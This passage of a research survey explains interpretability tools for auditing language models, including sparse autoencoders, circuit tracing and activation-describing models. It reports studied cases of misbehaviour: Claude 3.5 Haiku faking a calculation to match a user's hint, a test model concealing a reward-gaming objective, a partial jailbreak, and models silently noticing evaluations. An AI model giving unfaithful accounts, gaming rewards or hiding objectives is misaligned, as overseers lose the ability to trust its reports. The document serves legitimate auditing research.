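Labels can also be wrong on ordinary text. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that identified Italian topics almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.989, but was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature, for mentions of living rooms, had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French translations. It wasn't active on the French phrase, so its label was accurate in English but too broad.

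### Choosing which features to show

Zhong and colleagues gave their auditor about 20 features for each of the model's 26 layers, or about 520 per car. What the auditor learns therefore depends on how the features are ranked.

The simplest way to rank features is by strength, but some features are active on a large share of all text and can push more specific ones down the list. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) gives an example from a document-search model processing a passage about living costs in the 1960s. Features such as "Definitions and concept distinctions in text" dominated the ranking by strength. Weighting by rarity moved "Historical financial and social benchmarks circa 1960" to the top.

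The weighting comes from TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find words that are frequent in one document and rare elsewhere. In the version from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), the score of a feature is

score = (average strength over the chosen tokens) × log(1 / d)

where d is the share of tokens in a large body of text on which the feature is active. With natural logarithms, a feature that is active on half of all tokens has its strength multiplied by 0.7, and one that is active on 1% has it multiplied by 4.6. A variant in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) first subtracts the feature's usual strength.

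Cars are rare in general text, so in the car example this weighting favours every feature about cars, even those for the nine fields that don't matter.

Attribution ranks features by their estimated effect on the logit difference Δ instead. Changing f_i moves the activation along d_i, so the chain rule gives

attribution = f_i × ∂Δ/∂f_i = f_i × (d_i · ∂Δ/∂h)

This score estimates how much Δ would fall if the feature's strength were zero. A positive score means the feature pushes towards "yes". One backward pass computes the scores for every feature, but they have the same weaknesses as other gradient methods, such as missing the influence of a price that is far from its cutoff.

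A fourth option, if the auditor also has the model from before its fine-tuning, is to compare the two. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe earlier work at OpenAI that selected the features whose activations differed most before and after a harmful fine-tuning. They have since turned to attribution. A change in activation shows that training affected a feature, but not that the answer depends on it.

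### Two lists for the same car

The used BMW example shows how much the ranking matters. The table gives part of the output from two of the rankings that Zhong and colleagues tried. The second ranks features by rarity score and includes only those whose labels matched keywords such as "brand" and "price".

| Ranking | Layer | Feature label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0 | code structure and related programming concepts | +0.89 |
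| Attribution | 25 | terms related to artistic or cultural expressions | −7.44 |
| Attribution | 25 | references to legal or structured standards | −6.59 |
| Attribution | 25 | dialogue or quoted speech within the text | +4.25 |
| Rarity and keywords | 13 | phrases indicating the condition and quality of items | 26.96 |
| Rarity and keywords | 18 | affirmative answers | 72.27 |
| Rarity and keywords | 18 | describing condition | 40.63 |
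| Rarity and keywords | 18 | certain model year | 40.33 |
| Rarity and keywords | 23 | references to specific car models and features | 172.08 |
| Rarity and keywords | 23 | features related to automobile safety | 72.15 |

The attribution list is useless to an auditor, since its labels refer to art, law and code, and the prompt contains none of these. The formula suggests one reason for the mismatch. At the top layer, ∂Δ/∂h points roughly along u(yes) − u(no), so any active feature whose direction overlaps with this one gets a large score. The score measures the feature's effect on the output, which can have little to do with the activating text that the label describes.

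*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) draws the same distinction in experiments on changing a model's output. Features that closely matched a concept in the input were relatively ineffective at steering the model, even when they seemed relevant. Features whose associated words matched their effect on the output worked much better.

Filtering by keyword cut about 520 features to 137. The filtered list looks far more sensible, but it covers the brand, the model year and safety as well as condition, and nothing marks condition as the field that matters. The keywords came from the field names, so the auditor already had to know the candidate fields.

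How often labels mentioned condition revealed little about whether the rule used it. Across 80 car models, labels in the unfiltered rarity ranking mentioned condition an average of about 110 times per car when the rule ignored it and 123 times when the rule used it. They never mentioned color in either case. Words like "condition", "new" and "used" probably appear in many labels that have nothing to do with cars. Across all ten fields, scores based on SAE labels were no better than chance at picking out the fields in the rule.

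One possible explanation for the SAEs' weak results is that they came from the original Gemma model, and fine-tuning may have changed how the car models store information. Zhong and colleagues tested this by mixing general text into the fine-tuning data to preserve the original representations, but this made no clear difference to how much the SAE features helped.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

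Tiwari and colleagues split their truth probe into SAE features. Gemma-2-9B had to judge twelve sets of statements, on topics such as cities and inventors. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, using layer 20 activations at the last token of the prompt.

A linear probe's score splits neatly into SAE features. If w is the probe's direction, then, leaving out constants and whatever the SAE fails to rebuild,

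w · h ≈ f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + … + f_m(w · d_m)

They ranked the 16,384 features by the size of w · d_i, which measures alignment with the probe, and separately by the average size of the gradient of the logit difference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Two random lists would share about 0.6 on average, so the rankings are related, but most of the features best aligned with the probe are not among those the output is most sensitive to.

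To test the features, they subtracted f_i d_i from the activation for each one in a set and let the model continue. Shared features, which rank highly on both lists, flipped far more answers than those that ranked highly only for the probe. A further comparison, with 16 features in each set, shows why neither ranking is enough:

| Features removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score, including strength | 17.6% |
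| High on both rankings | 12.1% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

Alignment and gradient both leave out f_i, the feature's activation strength. A feature can point in exactly the right direction and still have almost no effect when removed, because it is barely active on these statements. The best set of features came from a learned selection that took strength into account. Removing that set flipped nearly as many answers as removing the probe's whole direction (18.1%). A probe can therefore help find features that the model uses, but its direction alone is not enough to identify them reliably. Tiwari and colleagues did not test the usual attribution score, the product of strength and gradient.

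The size of the change doesn't explain the results. The 16 features most aligned with the probe made up 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared features, but removing them flipped half as many answers as removing the shared features.

What the shared features represent is less clear. In a test on 800 statements, removing them flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The model said "False" more often but didn't become more honest. At the last token before the answer, features like these might represent whether the statement is true or just the answer the model is about to give.

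The effect also varied by topic, from 24% of answers about Spanish translations to none of those about animal classes. The flip rate peaked at 31% when 96 shared features were removed and fell to 10% when all 126 were removed, because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way.

All of these results come from one model, layer and SAE. When Tiwari and colleagues tried the method in another model, on a probe for code that cheats on its tests, the SAE's reconstruction kept only 26% of the probe's signal. Removing features flipped about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction but almost none on the real activations. An auditor who looked only at the features would have missed most of the signal the probe used.

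### Selective features with small effects

A feature can be active for exactly one thing and still contribute little to the answer. Munigety (2026) tested this in *From Correlation to Cause*, using GPT-2 Small and the task Jafari and colleagues used for RelP ("Mary gave a book to"), where the answer is the name that appears only once. Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 features on activations from the end of 2,000 such prompts.

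For each of the 16 names in the data, at least one feature was strongly active when that name was the answer (average strength 30 to 52) and weakly active when it was the repeated name (average at most 7). These could be described as the features that make the model choose each name.

Removing one of the features lowered the logit difference, which had a baseline of nearly 4, by an average of 0.67 on prompts where its name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. The effects were therefore specific but small. The model still answered 98% of the prompts correctly with 15 features removed at once. Those 15 features accounted for 31% of the variance in the activations, so the model still had plenty of other information.

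The most selective features did not have the largest effects. The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the answer as when Sid was the repeated name, but removing it lowered the logit difference by only 0.34. For "Jane", the ratio was 19 and the drop was 1.16. Across ten features, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. With so few features, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence that more selective features have smaller effects. It is better evidence that an auditor can't assume more selective features have larger effects.

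Munigety also reworded the prompts, for example to "it was John who handed a book to". The features stayed active, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. A feature can therefore remain a good detector while having less effect on the answer. The model is small and old, the SAE was trained on a single kind of sentence, and the features mostly encode the answer rather than the reason for it.

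### SAE features compared with plain probes

If SAE features match the concepts a model uses, a classifier trained on a few of them should need less data and make fewer mistakes than one trained on raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they found the features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a linear probe on the top 16 or 128.

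One study tested whether SAEs add anything for a researcher who already has other tools. For each task, the team chose the method that did best on validation data, first from five ordinary kinds of probe and then from those five plus SAE probes, and compared the test scores. With plenty of data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes lowered the average test score slightly.

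Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes in harder conditions, where a dictionary of meaningful concepts might make up for poor data: small training sets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test cases that differed from the training cases. SAE probes did not improve on plain probes on average in any of these conditions, and they often did worse when the test cases differed from the training cases.

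The SAE probes' apparent advantage also shrank against a stronger baseline. When SAE probes could use every token of the prompt and plain probes could use only the last token, SAE probes won on 19.6% of the tasks tested. When both could choose between the last token and the whole prompt, SAE probes won on 8.7%.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion when they tried to detect harmful intent in unfamiliar user prompts. SAEs did worse than linear probes, and the team made basic SAE research a lower priority. Both comparisons involve detecting a property that someone has already named and labelled, which is where a trained probe should be strongest.

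### Finding factors that nobody has named

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that SAEs are more useful when researchers don't yet know which concept they are looking for. A researcher can scan the features for surprising ones without first writing a list of candidates. For example, OpenAI found a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o while studying how narrow harmful training can make a model misbehave more widely.

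Kantamneni and colleagues had a smaller success of this kind. In one task, a feature that was mostly active on punctuation distinguished human writing from AI writing with an AUROC of 0.82. This led them to notice that the AI texts in the dataset usually ended in a full stop, while the human ones often ended in a space. They later found the same pattern by running a plain probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where it scored highest. SAEs were more convenient because their features already had labels and could show several patterns separately.

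Ahsan and Wallace tried both discovering and testing factors in medical decisions. They searched for the SAE features that best predicted a patient's race from hospital notes, only 4.3% of which mentioned it. In two Gemma 2 models, the best feature was one for African-American identity. It was active on words for race, but also on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration. The researchers had chosen race in advance, but they found these other associations without specifying them.

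They then strengthened this feature and asked whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening features for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The models' written reasons never mentioned race. These figures probably overstate the feature's ordinary influence, because the researchers chose a steering strength that produced many "yes" answers while keeping the text fluent.

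Removing the feature worked well on a simple task. When asked to invent a patient with cocaine abuse, the smaller model made 88% of the patients Black. Asking it to avoid stereotypes lowered the share to 64%, and removing the feature lowered it to 46%.

The results were much weaker on decisions about real notes. Ahsan and Wallace first used the black-box approach. They wrote the patient's race into each note, changed only that, and compared the logit differences for questions such as whether the patient was at risk of uterine fibroids. Race had a statistically significant effect in all five combinations of model and task, shifting the logit difference by 0.15 to 0.51 on average. Ahsan and Wallace don't report how often changing the race changed the model's answer.

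They then removed every feature whose label concerned race, seven in one model and nine in the other. Removing them changed the logit difference by at most 2.9% and narrowed the racial gap in only two of the five combinations, by 0.03 and 0.05. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race narrowed the gap in four, though it overcorrected on cocaine abuse.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic notes, information about race may be spread over many features and mixed with medical concepts. If so, an auditor would have to work out whether a feature with an ordinary medical label was a proxy for race, and removing the feature could also remove information the model needs for a sound diagnosis.

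## Circuit tracing

SAE features show what an activation contains at one layer, but not how it leads to the answer. Circuit tracing builds a graph that connects the input tokens to the output through features at successive layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version that most later work builds on. The graphs have revealed steps that models left out when explaining their answers, but they are partial, large and hard to check.

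### Replacing the MLPs

MLPs are the main obstacle to tracing. A single feature usually involves a great many MLP neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, so its effect on the next layer is hard to follow. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this with transcoders. A transcoder has the same two steps as an SAE and the same preference for few active features, but it takes an MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output ŷ:

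a = JumpReLU(W_enc x)

ŷ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_m d_m

Here a lists the feature strengths, each d is a feature's direction, and JumpReLU sets any strength below a threshold to zero.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. This shortens the graphs, because models often amplify the same information over many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step path, all through features for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features at layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it could hide steps that the model takes.

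Replacing every MLP in this way gives a replacement model. The largest one built for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features, and it chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The test excluded the easiest cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a copy that differs half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular decision, so Ameisen and colleagues adjust it to fit one prompt at a time.

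### Building the graph for one prompt

Researchers first run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights and the factors by which it rescales activations. They hold both fixed in the copy that uses the transcoder. They then add "error nodes", which have no interpretation, to supply whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The adjusted copy reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly.

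That match is guaranteed, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about circuits in general, noting that two very different functions can agree at a single input.

With attention and rescaling fixed, the features' thresholds are the only nonlinear steps left. Each feature's input is therefore a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and each contribution is an edge in the graph:

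A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the strength of the source node s (1 for an input token). The weight w(s→t) is how much one unit of s adds to the input of the target t on this prompt.

Suppose the graph for the used BMW contains this path, with invented numbers:

"used" → feature for second-hand goods → Δ

The word "used" adds 3 to the feature's input and other words add 1, for a total of 4. This is above the feature's threshold of 2, so the feature is active with strength 4. If the weight w from the feature to Δ is 0.5, that edge contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to Δ, of which 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 comes from "used". If everything else in the graph adds −0.2, Δ is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 and the answer is yes.

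Removing "used" changes the answer to no. Without the word, the feature's input is only 1, below its threshold, so the feature switches off and Δ loses the full 2. Going by the path alone, Δ should fall only to 0.3, which is still a yes. The edges show how the numbers add up on this prompt, which isn't always enough to predict what happens when the prompt changes.

### Pruning, labelling and testing

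A real graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1. With M for the resulting matrix, they add up paths of every length:

influence = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

Pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. In one example, where the model was prompted for an acronym, 55 nodes were left.

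Researchers then label the remaining features by reading the texts that activate them and the words they promote, and group features that play the same role. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "digital" in different contexts, but only the initial D mattered for the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by hand because no automatic method they tried was good enough. *ADAG* (2026) automates both the labeling and the grouping, and traces the model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder features.

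The last step is to test the graph on the original model. Researchers suppress a group of features, often by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual strength, and measure the effect on later features and on the output. If attention stays frozen, suppressing a feature will nearly always weaken the features it feeds directly, because the edges between them were computed from the same weights. The informative results are therefore effects two or more steps away and changes in the answer.

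### An addition that the model misdescribes

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked the model to add 36 and 59, then asked how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens.

The graph showed two parallel routes. One estimated the size of the sum, with a feature for totals near 92. The other worked out the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Together they gave 95.

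Interventions mostly supported this. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit route weakened, the size estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The 8 would fit 9 + 9 in the ones place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91, so the exact digits are weak evidence.

The same last-digit feature was active in academic citations, where the model seemed to add a journal's volume number to its founding year. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted publication year from 1995 to 1998. This suggests that the model uses the procedure shown in the graph across different kinds of prompts.

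However, the only decision factors here are the two numbers, which anyone could find by changing them and watching the output. Tracing corrected the model's account of its procedure but did not reveal a hidden factor.

### Reasoning backwards from a hint

In a second case, the written reasoning did hide a factor. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to work out five times the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot do reliably without a calculator. The user said they had got 4. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation and gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes 4 when multiplied by 5.

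In the graph, the 0.8 came from features for the user's "4" and for dividing by 5. The model had worked backwards from the suggested answer. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "4", "5" or division by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. For an easier problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model really calculating.

The researchers then changed the suggested answer. In the cosine problem, the reasoning always ended at the new suggestion, while in the square-root problem the model kept the correct answer. This test is enough to show that the hint is a decision factor, and it needs no access to activations. The graph also showed the intermediate step, division by 5, but not why the model used the hint. The researchers already had a clear guess about what they would find. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*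 (2026) builds on the idea by tracing selected words in a model's reasoning.

### A hidden objective

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the test model that exploits supposed scoring biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Its training penalised it for mentioning these biases. One feature represented the biases as a concept. It was active in all 100 short prompts formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but in only one of the same prompts without that formatting.

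One supposed bias favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. In the graph for such a verse, features for the conversation format activated the bias features, which combined with poetry features to start the extra verse. Suppressing the bias features cut the verse's probability from about 48% to 12%. In a reply about law schools, the same intervention cut irrelevant advice to call the emergency services from 42% of samples to 6%, and advice to vote from 56% to 0%.

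In the graph for the chocolate bias, by contrast, most of the push towards "chocolate" came directly from features for cooking, and the route through the bias features was weak. The model seemed to have learned a habit of recommending chocolate when the subject was cooking, as well as a general aim. Sampling could show that the model recommends chocolate too often, but not that two routes lead to the recommendation.

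### What the replacement misses

These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small part of the model's computation. They warn that an audit that found nothing wrong using these tools would be only modest evidence that the model is safe.

Error nodes are one reason circuit tracing can fail. In one example, a user wrote a request for malware in scrambled text, and the model refused. Almost every node at the scrambled words was an error node, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from.

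Graphs also leave out inactive features, even though their inactivity can affect the model's answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and features for a familiar name suppress them. To explain why the model answered, an auditor would have to know that the default features were inactive. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

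A few studies have measured how closely the graphs match the original model. Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the graphs' influence scores. The rank correlation was 0.72. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports median correlations of 0.57 to 0.69 for similar graphs of models that generate images.

A stricter test applied the same small change to the original model and to its adjusted copy. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they matched much less closely after further layers. This matters for finding decision factors because information about the car's condition may pass through many layers before it reaches the answer.

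Replacement models can match the original model much more often on narrow tasks. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters had the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time on the prompts under study. That figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 50%, because the models, transcoders and prompts all differ. A high match rate is also easier to reach when only a few answers are plausible.

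*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a transcoder may also predict an MLP's output well by learning shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar text. One way to check for this is to compare their derivatives, which measure how each output changes when the input changes slightly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) did this for six public transcoders for Gemma 3 models. In late layers, the transcoders' derivatives matched the MLP's less closely than those of a sparse selection of the MLP's own neurons, with cosine similarity 0.1 to 0.2 lower. Nearly all of the transcoders' match came from features that closely resembled single neurons. A proposed remedy is to penalise differences in derivatives during training.

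### Attention taken as given

Because the method freezes attention, a graph can show what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to a feature active just after the label "(B)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct option.

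Freezing attention can reverse the result of an intervention. In one jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training), Claude 3.5 Haiku followed a disguised harmful request for one sentence, then wrote "However" and refused. Lindsey and colleagues switched off the features that mark a new sentence. With attention frozen, the model mostly refused straight away, without the "However", but when they let attention respond to the change, the model kept complying.

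This limitation may be especially serious for the car models. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned only two sets of weights in each layer, both in attention. One helps determine which positions each position attends to, and the other what information it takes from them. The graph can include changes in that information, but it can't explain changes in which positions are attended to. If the models learned part of the purchase rule by changing which positions they attend to, the graph would leave that part out.

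### Features from before fine-tuning

Like the SAEs, the public transcoders that Zhong and colleagues used were trained on the original Gemma model and may have lacked features for the purchase rule. Fine-tuning left the MLP weights unchanged, so the transcoders still approximated the right MLPs, but the inputs to those MLPs may have changed.

The test model with the hidden objective suggests that this problem does not always make the method fail. Lindsey and colleagues trained its transcoder on general text, without any of the conversations that taught the model its biased behaviour, and still found the bias features. However, that text included fictional documents describing the biases, and an auditor without those documents might not have found the features.

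Training a new transcoder for every model would take a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the small Gemma 2 model takes about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Training one for each of the 720 test models that Zhong and colleagues made would take about 150,000 hours.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) learns features for the difference between a model and its fine-tuned version. Its graphs contain only these features, the input tokens and the outputs, all connected through the original model. This could suit an auditor who wants to know what fine-tuning added, though a judge model rated some of the features uninterpretable.

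### More output than an auditor can use

Each graph explains one output token on one prompt. A graph for the used BMW might show that "used" pushed towards yes, but not whether the price would have mattered for a more expensive car. An auditor would have to compare many graphs, and the same idea can appear as different features in different graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve.

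Reading a graph also takes time. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can often see the main mechanisms within ten minutes and the overall picture in one or two hours, plus more time for testing. Long inputs are harder. When *CodeCircuit* (2026) traced the small Gemma 2 model, it kept at most 8,192 features per graph and skipped prompts of more than 550 characters, a limit that would exclude a typical loan application.

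For the car models, Zhong and colleagues gave the graphs as text to the auditor, GPT-5.1. They used *circuit-tracer*, an open library that computes the direct effects between tokens, features, error nodes and outputs. The text listed each feature's position, label and strength, and each edge's weight. The full output was too long for GPT-5.1, so they kept only features related to the ten fields and cut the text to about 200,000 tokens.

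The auditor predicted the model's decisions no better with these graphs than with the sampled answers alone. This is partly due to the filtering, which, like the keyword filter on SAE features, keeps fields that don't matter. It could also remove the features that connect the car's condition to the answer. Zhong and colleagues leave better ways of presenting the graphs to future work. One option would be to add up each field's total influence on the answer, which would give the auditor ten numbers per car, much like the field scores from RelP.

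## Models trained to describe activations in words

An auditor can train a second language model to take activations as input and describe them in ordinary sentences, instead of sorting through feature labels or a graph. Some of these describing models answer the auditor's questions about the activations. Others write a short text without being asked a question, and a further model has to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The output can name things that appear in neither the prompt nor the original model's answer, but the describing model is a capable language model, so some of what it writes may be a guess.

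### Answering questions about activations

Training a model to answer questions about activations requires activations with known contents. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) got them by adding an instruction to an ordinary prompt, as in "Be a pirate. What color is the sky?", which led to the reply "It be blue, matey!" For part of the data, they saved only the activations at the question about the sky, because the describing model could have read the word "pirate" directly from the activations at the instruction. The saved activations still contain traces of the instruction because attention carries some of it forward to later words.

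OpenAI's o1-preview then wrote questions and answers about each instruction, such as "What is the model's goal?" and "To sail the Seven Seas." The describing model was a copy of the target model, a Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It received the target's layer 15 activations as if they were words, followed by a question, and training minimised

loss = −log P(answer | activations, question)

over 16,732 examples. The loss is low when the describing model gives the known answer a high probability.

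Pan and colleagues tested whether the describing model could identify a hidden system prompt (instructions the user doesn't see). Given only the target model's activations at the user's message, it did 10.8 percentage points better than GPT-4, which read both the message and the target model's reply. In one case, the system prompt told the target model to pretend to be Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and the target model wrote a sentence about a codebreaker. The sentence fits Alan Turing equally well, but the describing model answered "information theory". However, GPT-4 had only one reply, and an auditor who could ask the target model another question would have more evidence.

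Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to describe activations using a wider mix of tasks. They added yes-or-no classification questions and the task of predicting the text just before or after an activation, which needs no labels. More data and more kinds of data both improved the results.

They then tested these oracles on models fine-tuned to have hidden facts or harmful tendencies, although the oracles had been trained only on activations from the original models. For a model trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, they took the activation at the marker that opens the model's reply and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word?" The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks. On the fourth, where prompting alone could get the model to reveal its secret, another method did better.

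### Rebuilding the activation from the text

A question can suggest its own answer, and an auditor has to know what to ask. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid both problems. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced them at Anthropic. A describing model receives one activation h and writes a text of up to about 500 tokens. A second model, the reconstructor, reads only the text and outputs an estimate ĥ. Both start as copies of the target model, and training minimises the average of

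loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The describing model learns by reinforcement learning, which makes texts more likely if they led to a small error. To measure progress, the researchers compare the error with that of always guessing the average activation h̄:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − average ‖h − ĥ‖² / average ‖h − h̄‖²

This loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score rose. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read snippets of text and listed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. This brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8. The descriptions thus started out as another model's guesses about what activations contain.

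The two models could have developed a private code, so the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Many details in the descriptions were false. For a passage about Korean history, the description named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general topic were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be right. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training even as reconstruction improved. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one on average, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

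An auditor can check a claim about the prompt against the prompt itself. For example, if a description gave the used BMW 300 horsepower, the auditor would see that this was wrong. The auditor has no such check for a claim about why the model recommended the car.

### What the descriptions found in audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on the test model that exploits supposed scoring biases. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the root cause of this behavior: the model had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon. Agents that could talk to the model and read NLA descriptions sometimes succeeded without access to its training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models, the systems that score answers during training.

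SAEs trained on the same general text did not reliably help. NLAs also didn't help when the agent could search the documents that had taught the model about the biases, because it found them almost immediately. The descriptions didn't significantly increase the number of separate biases that agents found. They mainly helped the agent connect odd behaviour it had already seen by sampling to a common cause.

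In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one transcript, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user had written "vodka", the most obvious cue. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language.

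A case like this doesn't show that the activations were needed to find the cause, because a strong model might have guessed it from the behaviour alone, as Claude Opus did in the four cases mentioned earlier.

NLAs may be more useful for checking whether a model has noticed that it is being tested, which is hard to do by sampling. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts (4%), both about designing tests. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test in its own text.

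The 5% threshold is close to the noise, because with 50 descriptions per response, a false alarm in one description per thousand would flag about 5% of responses. Better evidence for the measure comes from a test in which the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. As expected, the flagged share fell or stayed the same on every evaluation, although several of the differences were within noise.

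The method can also miss a model's awareness of being tested when the model states it openly. On a blackmail test, it flagged fewer responses than reading the model's text did. The 50 tokens often did not include the short passage where the model mentioned a test, and even descriptions of activations right next to that passage did not mention a test.

### Guessing from the prompt or from background knowledge

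A description can be correct without reflecting anything specific to the target model. The describing model could work out the prompt from the activations and answer as any reader of that prompt would, or it could draw on its own knowledge of the subject.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested for both. They studied the describing model from LatentQA and an earlier method, Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a copy of the model with no further training, along with a prompt asking about it. They asked about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a control, they gave the same questions and the original text to a model with no access to the activations.

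With Llama 3, the LatentQA model got 64% right on average, Patchscopes 38%, and the text-only control 64%. With Ministral, the figures were 61%, 27% and 68%. Pan and colleagues had found on these questions that LatentQA beat linear probes by 32.2 percentage points. But the control did as well as LatentQA without activations, so that lead doesn't show that the method reveals anything beyond the text.

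Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the prompt from layer 15 activations, and asked an ordinary Llama 3 to answer from the reconstructed text, which also got 64% right. A describing model could therefore succeed by recovering the prompt from the activations, although this result doesn't prove that it does.

The researchers tested for background knowledge by fine-tuning target models on biographies of invented people, so that only the target models had been trained on details such as each person's country and favourite food. In one version, these details fit what people might guess from the name. In a second, they shuffled the details between people, and in a third, they made up both the names and the details. The table shows the average accuracy across six details for Llama 3.

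| Invented people | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details fit the name | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Details shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Names and details made up | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The describing models did reasonably well only when the details could be guessed from the name. When the target had been trained on shuffled details, their answers matched the unshuffled details more often than the shuffled ones it was trained on. Patchscopes' 12% is probably mostly luck, since it produces one answer for each layer and counts as correct if any of them is right.

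The reverse test also suggests that describing models rely on what they learned in training. Li and colleagues trained the describing model on made-up people, then gave it activations from a target model that had not been trained on those people. The LatentQA model gave the "right" details 12–45% of the time, depending on the detail. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, but the information could not have come from the target's activations.

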